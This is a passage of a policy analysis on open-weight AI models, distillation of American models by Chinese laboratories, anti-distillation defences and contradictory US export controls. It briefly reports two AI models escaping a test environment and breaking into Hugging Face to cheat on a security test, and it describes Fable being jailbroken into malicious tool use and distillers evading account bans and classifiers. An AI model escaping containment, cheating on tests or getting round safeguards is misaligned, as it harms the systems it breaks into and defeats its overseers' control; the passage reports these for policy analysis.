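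Well over a hundred companies opposed restrictions in an open letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models lower costs and keep customers from depending on one provider. They also said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outsiders can look for faults in an open model, whereas a closed model's failures may go unnoticed. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after publishing them. Google and OpenAI signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

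Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

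Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does, especially in biology, where he fears an attacker could make a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. The letter's argument is more convincing for software, which defenders can repair much faster.

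An incident in July 2026 supports the letter's point about defence. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the intrusion, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The company then ran a four-bit version of GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) explains. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days.

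If Hugging Face had obtained approval under a verification programme before the attack, it might have avoided the refusals. But approval would not have let the company keep all its sensitive data on its own machines. Defenders who need to do that have to use an open model or persuade a closed developer to give them its weights.

A ban on Chinese models would also be hard to enforce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an outright ban is almost impossible because anybody can download the files. The government could stop cloud companies from hosting the models and contractors from using them, but it could not stop hosts in other countries or criminals who have a copy. An Entity List designation would also mainly affect companies that obey the law.

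Even a perfect ban on Chinese open models would not gain much time. If every copy of them had disappeared, the best remaining open model in early December 2026 would have been Amazon's Ergo, by Raschka's measure. Open models would then have been 177 days behind the closed frontier instead of 93, a gain of 84 days.

Restrictions make more sense as protection for the businesses that use the models. Senator Cotton's office warned in a letter that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors, and that auditing them gives only limited assurance. If that is the concern, a rule for defence contractors is a good way to address it, because contractors are easy to identify and have good reason to comply.

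Testing is the main alternative to a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models to pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before anyone may sell them in the United States. This would give developers who want American customers a reason to improve their safeguards, but a criminal could still download a model that failed. The White House has so far relied only on voluntary cooperation before release. Its unpublished framework for frontier models explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios.

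### Marginal risk

Much of the debate about open releases concerns *marginal risk*, the harm people could do with a new model beyond what they could already do without it. If a new open model helps attackers no more than an older one does, publishing it adds very little risk, even if its abilities look alarming on their own.

How much Kimi K3 adds to attackers' capabilities depends on which models they could already use. Four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack in earlier tests, so Kimi K3 offered attackers nothing new compared with them. But those models have safeguards when the public uses them. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, is the better comparison for attackers whom those safeguards stop. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the attack once.

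Moonshot seems to have chosen the more permissive baseline. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, as AsiaOne quotes it. Under that rule it could publish a model as good as the best closed one, which would give everybody abilities that American developers reserve for vetted users.

Comparing each new model only with the latest open one creates a different problem, because it can miss gains that build up over several releases. Developers could publish six models in a row, each getting one step further through the network than the last. Each release would look harmless, but together they would add as much as the move from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3. Regulators could avoid this by comparing all six with the open models available on a fixed date.

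As the gap between closed and open models shrinks, restricting a closed model becomes less useful. A blocked attacker can soon use an open model instead, while legitimate users are inconvenienced as much as before. Open releases become riskier, though, because defenders have had less time to use the closed models to find and repair flaws. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 32% are left when an open model with the same skill comes out after seven months (0.85^7 ≈ 0.32). If it comes out after two months, 72% are left.

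The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested these fears. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the first Mythos model had leaked in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 was just as capable and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, he was less comfortable with the word "fine", though he still expected the industry to cope.

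His original reasoning was weak in any case. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the first Mythos model's 165. More importantly, its weights came out months after selected defenders began using Mythos to find flaws. A quiet first month may mean that the defenders' preparation helped, so it is poor evidence about what a leak in April would have done.

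## How far does distillation undo the controls?

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a hosted model's abilities without getting its weights. It weakens access controls most, because another laboratory can train on a model's answers and publish the result as an open-weight model that nobody can recall. It weakens chip controls less, because the laboratory still needs a strong model of its own to start from. A hosted model's safeguards also limit what others can copy from it, unless they can copy from an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

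### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the best-known form of distillation in 2015, in which a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training minimises

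L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

summed over the whole vocabulary. This loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher gives three words 90%, 8% and 2%, and the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The student's loss is 0.60, and it falls to 0.38 if the student matches the teacher exactly. The student learns which word is best and also how good the alternatives are. Hinton's team made the alternatives more visible by dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 69%, 21% and 10%.

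A company using somebody else's API usually can't do this, because the API returns text and at most a few of the probabilities. It trains on sampled answers instead. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to make the teacher's answer y to a question x as likely as possible under the student:

L = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

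summed over the tokens of the answer. With enough samples this leads to the same result, because the teacher picks the first word 90% of the time. But each sample shows only one choice. In 100 samples the second word would turn up about eight times, give or take three, whereas the original method supplies the exact figure at once.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before the final answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%.

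The teacher can also write tasks or grade attempts for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. The teacher may need only a few tokens to grade an attempt that is thousands of tokens long.

Distillation transfers style, reasoning habits and skill with tools well, but facts less well. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident manner but got far more facts wrong than ChatGPT did. A model trained this way must already have learned most of what it knows from its initial training on a huge body of text.

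DeepSeek published some of the best public evidence on distillation in January 2025. It fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 training examples produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%. So distilling a strong model into a smaller one can work better than training the smaller one with reinforcement learning, and it is much cheaper. But DeepSeek had to create R1 first, and it concluded that going beyond the best existing models would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

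### What American developers allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers.

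Anthropic's counts later grew much larger. Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in September and gave figures for five of them:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
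| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In an earlier letter to lawmakers, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. Either the campaign grew sharply afterwards, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

Not every exchange in these counts became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from outside vendors, which would not appear in a count of SenseTime's own requests.

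In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese firms. The US agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also called distillation the core of the firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement". China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

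The agencies were careless with dates in their advisory. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after DeepSeek first published both models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period they give is wrong. Anthropic's account is more specific and therefore more convincing, although it comes from a competitor and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Neither document measures how much the copying improved any Chinese model.

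### How 0.2% of the data can matter

Nobody has published the average length of the exchanges. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges reported in February contain

16 × 10^6 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10 tokens,

or 32 billion. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, is almost 500 times larger, so the harvested text would be only about 0.2% of it. The assumption may well be too low. Anthropic told 许's readers that it had turned away paid traffic from distillers running to trillions of tokens, which suggests long exchanges, though that figure presumably includes the text that users send as well as the answers. At 10,000 tokens each, the share would be about 1%.

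The 0.2% figure understates the importance of the copying, because a developer uses these answers at the end of training, when the model already knows a great deal and has to learn how to apply it. The answers are worked solutions to problems that the distiller chose, while most of the 15 trillion tokens are ordinary text that was never meant to teach a model anything. DeepSeek made a large difference to its small models with 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the 16 million exchanges.

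The answers are also cheap. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $800,000. The agencies rightly complain that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on such data. That figure also leaves out the American developers' research that made the answers possible, which is probably the larger omission.

The computing power required shows what distillation can't replace. Suppose that the student uses 50 billion parameters for each token, as in the earlier illustration for Kimi K3. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the harvested answers takes

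6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 10^22 operations,

or about nine hours on the 760 H100s that the November chip rule allows without a licence. The initial training on 15 trillion tokens would take the same chips about six months. Reinforcement learning comes on top of both, and it uses a lot of computing power because the student has to generate a great many attempts of its own.

Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extracting a model's answers at scale requires advanced chips. The conclusion is mostly right, but training on the extracted answers takes few chips. A laboratory needs most of its chips to build a student model good enough to benefit from those answers.

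Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said that the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and companies have reasons to blame foreign restrictions for delays. Still, the accounts suggest that Chinese laboratories depend on both answers from American models and American chips, and that having one does not make up for losing the other.

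### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot had not commented by the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded".

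Moonshot would have had little time to distil Fable into K3. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, the public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks in all. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

He is right if the claim is that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable's answers, but Moonshot could instead have used Fable to improve a nearly finished model. At Moonshot's average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, 18 days would give 4.5 million exchanges, or 9 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per exchange. Training on them once would take about two and a half hours on 760 H100s, under the same assumptions as before. Moonshot would still have had to select the data and test the result, but the dates don't rule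 out a late round of fine-tuning.

The public evidence is stronger for Moonshot's use of Anthropic's other models than for its use of Fable. Anthropic says the laboratories' campaigns targeted its Opus-class models, and that most of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3 but give no quantity. Moonshot very probably trained on Claude's answers and may have used some of Fable's at the end, but months of access to Opus would have given it far more material.

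Several people who know the field doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. Uren quotes Dean Ball's view that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation", although Ball works for OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to say the opposite. Nathan Lambert thinks that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He argues that if fine-tuning on a better model's answers were enough, everybody could catch up with K3 by using K3's answers. His argument was a little premature, since K3 had been out for only a week, but it applies to older Chinese models too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable in one evaluator's tests of building websites and other user interfaces. A distilled model can sometimes beat the model it learned from at a particular task, but it usually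 needs further training of its own to do so.

### Do copied models lag at dangerous tasks?

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing browser exploits than at general coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but hardly any exploits. The British and American testers worked without those safeguards, so they saw abilities that a distiller could rarely have reached.

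This explanation is plausible, but other evidence doesn't fit it well. Z.ai also harvested Claude's answers, yet by CAISI's estimate its GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability. If blocked answers were the main cause of K3's weakness, GLM-5.2 should have lagged more in hacking too. K3 may instead have had less reinforcement learning on tasks that require a long series of correct steps, such as writing a working browser exploit.

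Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a better test. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. GLM-5.3 became the best open model at hacking. If this account is accurate, Fable's classifiers protected Fable's abilities from copying but hardly slowed Z.ai, which copied from other models instead. How much a safeguard limits copying therefore depends on the least protected model of similar ability. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its own safeguards were stronger, though its account also implies that those on Opus 4.6 failed to prevent copying.

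Even when a model blocks dangerous answers, its harmless ones can teach another model some dangerous skills, since general reasoning helps with nearly everything. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a protected model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry. Anthropic reports a similar effect in biology and hacking from its own research. Copied models are therefore likely to lag behind frontier models at dangerous tasks but still be unsafe, because they gain some of the teacher's skills without its refusals.

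### What the defences achieve and cost

**Closing accounts** is slow to stop an organised buyer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together. The three American agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare records with cloud companies and other developers.

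**Pattern detection** looks for distillation across many requests. It can't be detected from a single request to analyse some data, but it can be from tens of thousands of variations on that request sent by hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand.

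**Hiding the reasoning** removes the most valuable part of the answer. Developers leave the reasoning out or show a summary of it. In Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8, this lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points, a useful reduction, but the student could still repair most of the test's software. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. In August, Anthropic also began preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation on its newest models, which forced some developers to change their software.

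Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods together cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. The delay to GLM-5.5 gives this some outside support. But Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects on its own platform, not transcripts that laboratories buy elsewhere or answers they collect from other developers' models. The remaining data could still be useful. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million, and DeepSeek's small models improved greatly with 800,000 examples.

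The defences cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers. A developer that does nothing keeps that income, and if its model is good enough, it also gains the customers that a stricter competitor has turned away. Stout also sees a moral hazard in government bans on the copies, because they give developers less reason to secure the APIs that made the copying possible.

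**Altering the answers** is the least developed defence. Antidistillation sampling uses a stand-in for the student to work out which words would be least useful to learn from, then slightly shifts the teacher's choice of words towards them. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the method can make a model switch languages in the middle of an English problem. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman (2026) also finds broken sentences and repetition, even where the final answers stay correct, and proposes changing only a few sentences that strongly influence the result.

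Another approach lets the teacher model reason normally, then rewrites the reasoning to make it less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced the accuracy of student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Telling the teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning from the start hardly worked, since students trained on that reasoning came within 3% of students trained on normal reasoning.

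Such results probably overstate the protection against a serious laboratory, because most of these experiments use small students that learn from whatever they receive, while a real laboratory checks its data. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student that could choose how much weight to give each example favoured the clean ones. The American agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer may unknowingly build a product on slightly worse answers, whereas a customer who is blocked at least knows about it and can complain.

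### Contracts, trade secrets and sanctions

Developers' terms of service generally forbid using their models to build competing ones, so the obvious first step is to sue for breach of contract. This works best against an identifiable company with assets in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment. A Chinese laboratory that buys access from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and the reseller may be a shell company.

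Copyright gives developers little protection against distillation, because American courts require a human author and developers commonly give customers the rights to the answers. Trade-secret law is more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It allows reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of false accounts would strengthen a developer's case. Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a trade secret better than answers that the developer sells to anybody. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting insurance quotes from a website in bulk could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could similarly argue that 16 million answers together reveal information that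 a single answer does not.

The case for sanctions would also be stronger if the government could show that distillers took trade secrets and did not merely break the terms of a subscription. A law that took effect in January 2023 requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The Entity List designation that Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened in July could make chips harder for a laboratory to get. That would hurt it more than losing one set of accounts, but would not affect any model it has already published.

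Any rule also has to allow ordinary distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and both Anthropic and Kratsios call this legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials are describing distillation as theft when it involves fraudulent accounts, evasion or broken terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem and called it "definitely a technical issue". Critics add that American developers' complaints about copying are hard to take seriously because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of copyrighted text without asking.

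That history doesn't excuse stolen credit cards or false identities, but it suggests that the law should target those acts rather than the training method. The agencies' advisory blurs this distinction by listing gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model with open weights under a licence that lets anyone use it, including to train other models.

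## What do contradictory controls do to a policy's credibility?

When a government's controls contradict each other, people start planning for the next reversal. American policy gave them reason to in 2025 and 2026, when Washington loosened controls on chip sales to China, cut allies off from two hosted models for 18 days, and twice suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The June cutoff angered allied politicians and led some companies to arrange backups, but nobody has yet shown that customers left American models in large numbers.

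### What each audience has to believe

A control is credible if the people it affects expect the government to do what it has announced. The target has to expect denial to last; otherwise it can wait, or stock up whenever the rules loosen. If the aim is to win concessions, the target also has to expect denial to end once it concedes. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that threats in general work only alongside a believable promise not to carry them out if the other side complies. A government's record affects both expectations. The political scientist Timothy Peterson found in 2013 that countries gave in to American sanctions threats less often when the United States had recently backed down against another country.

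A policy is credible only if companies expect its rules to apply to their competitors too, and its permissions to last long enough to be worth using. In January 2016 the United States lifted many of its sanctions on Iran, and that May the secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers to reassure them about doing legitimate business there. Most large banks stayed away, partly because they feared that the United States would reimpose the sanctions, which it did in 2018.

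Allies need to expect that their own supplies will continue, and they want the leading country to share the cost of a control. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. That summer it also extended an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed companies that honoured their pipeline contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. Lisa Martin examined this case and others in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) and found that countries join sanctions more readily when the leading country visibly bears costs.

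### Two years of American decisions

| Date | Layer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hardware, weights | BIS issues the Diffusion rule on chips and closed weights |
| April 2025 | Hardware | The government requires licences to sell H20 chips to China |
| May 2025 | Hardware, weights | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion rule |
| Summer 2025 | Hardware | The government agrees to grant H20 licences |
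| September 2025 | Mainly hardware | BIS extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| November 2025 | Mainly hardware | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year |
| December 2025 | Hardware | The administration decides to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Hardware | BIS replaces its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review |
| April 2026 | Hardware, access | Commerce opens a programme to promote exports of American AI |
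| 2 June 2026 | Access | The president orders voluntary testing and disclaims any licensing of models |
| 12 June 2026 | Access | Commerce requires licences for all foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | Access | Commerce lifts that requirement |
| 9 November 2026 | Mainly hardware | BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months |
| 19 November 2026 | Hardware | BIS restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies |
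| 19 November 2026 | Weights | BIS removes the only entry for model weights |

Of these decisions, only the 2 June executive order set out to classify models by testing their capabilities, and it was voluntary.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see more consistency in the chip rules than the table suggests, describing a clear long-term trend since October 2022 towards wider controls on advanced computing, although BIS has moved "in fits and starts". A Chinese company could therefore reasonably expect restrictions to continue in general without knowing what it will be able to buy next year, so it has a reason to buy as much as it can whenever the rules loosen.

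### The rule on affiliates

The Entity List names companies one by one, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the licence requirement to any company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies (International Trade Insights, 2025). Holdings are added together, so if one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, a supplier to that firm needs a licence.

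The administration agreed to suspend the rule as part of its trade deal with China, announced on 1 November 2025. The suspension began on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for six weeks. In the document that suspended the rule, BIS also set its return for 10 November 2026. But five days before that date, BIS filed the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not consider the public comments it had received on the original rule.

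Tracing the owners of every Chinese customer costs an exporter money, and the exporter may need the results in January or may never need them. By then, listed companies will have had 14 months to buy through their subsidiaries or reduce their shareholdings below 50%. Whether many have done so is unknown.

The abandoned Diffusion rule accidentally caused a similar problem. It had moved an older requirement, covering chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, to a different part of the regulations. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Until then, Pillsbury wrote, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A cautious exporter might have refused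 to sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, while a competitor relied on the announcement and made the sale.

### Chips for China, no model for Norway

In January 2026 BIS made it possible for Chinese companies to buy the H200 chip. Five months later Commerce cut off access to two hosted models for everyone without American citizenship or permanent residence, including Norwegians and Canadians.

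Both the chips and the models needed a licence, but chip sellers could apply before shipping anything and had published conditions to work with, such as the BIS cap on shipments to China at half of American volume. Anthropic already had hundreds of millions of users when it received its letter on a Friday afternoon, and the letter took effect immediately. Commerce also made no exception for allies, although the Diffusion rule had made one for 18 of them.

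The order also undercut the Commerce Department's own export promotion. In April, the department had invited American companies to form groups and compete for federal support to sell complete AI packages abroad. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, warned that foreign governments feared American "kill switches" and that verbal assurances would not be enough, though it acknowledged that the fears might be overblown. Two months later, Commerce showed that it could get a hosted model switched off worldwide in an evening.

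### Why Fable and not GPT-5.5?

Commerce took no action on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June, although British tests had found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6% (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), a difference within the margin of error (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026).

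UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Results on a second network are better evidence that Mythos was ahead, because the newer version completed that attack in three of ten attempts and no model had completed it before.

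None of these tests covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so GPT-5.5 was probably weaker at this. But GPT-5.5 was one of the models that reproduced what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable, and Anthropic said other public models could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

The government's best argument for treating the two differently is that a jailbreak of Fable could expose a stronger model. Some evidence supported this concern. Three days before the order, a UK AISI researcher wrote that within a few hours his team had got Fable to answer single malicious questions. After two more days of testing, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

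The government did not publish this argument as a standard. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards the government might have used. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary something it couldn't get elsewhere. Under a capability test, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, because waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean acting too late. The capability test is easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

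Neither test easily explains the June order. Incremental risk is a weak justification because GPT-5.5 already offered the help that Amazon had obtained. Concern about the ability itself would have called for restricting GPT-5.5 as well. A test based on how much a future jailbreak might expose could justify the distinction, but companies would need to know about it in advance to comply.

Within two weeks the administration was treating the two companies more alike. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its next model. But this was an arrangement between officials and one company, so a third developer could not have read it to work out its own position.

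The government also described its own role inconsistently. In the executive order of 2 June, the president disclaimed any power to require advance clearance for models. Four weeks later, when Commerce lifted its controls, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, part of Commerce, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

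### Is using an API an export?

China's draft rules of October 2026 give a clear answer to a question that American officials have answered both ways.

| Action | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses a hosted model | Not an export under advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014, but treated as one in June 2026 | Not an export |
| A developer publishes weights | Not controlled | An export, usually with an automatic licence |
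| A developer sends unpublished weights abroad | No entry of their own since November 2026, though some recipients still need a licence | An export that needs a licence if the model is restricted |

The Chinese ministry reasoned that users of an API don't receive the technology, which is close to what BIS itself had said about cloud software. In June, Commerce restricted foreign access to models whose weights never left the country, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In November, BIS removed the entry for the weights, which are much easier to think of as an export.

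The November change altered the written rules more than it altered practice, because BIS had not enforced the weights entry since May 2025. But Commerce has still not said whether it considers foreign use of a hosted model an export. A bank in Jakarta that read both countries' rules would find more assurance about API access in the Chinese draft.

The bank would be unwise to rely on that assurance, because Beijing can also change its rules. CNAS calls the draft a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. A foreign government that worries about American kill switches may worry just as much about Chinese spying.

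### What allies and customers did

Allied politicians reacted within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone but warned, "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, spoke of an American "kill-switch", and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models to avoid "digital colonization". In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns complained that hospitals piloting the model had lost access to it. President Emmanuel Macron promoted AI work between France and India at an event in Nice that weekend.

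These statements are good evidence of anger, but less so of policy. By 14 June the European Union had made no formal response to the directive, according to a tracker by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The tracker also lists a Japanese programme that addresses dependence on foreign AI, but Japan adopted it on 12 June, the day of the order, so it can't have been a response.

The clearest reported action came from France, which announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic case. Tom's Hardware, which takes this from Reuters, also mentions European moves away from American messaging, search and office software. Those moves also have other causes, and none replaces an AI model like Fable.

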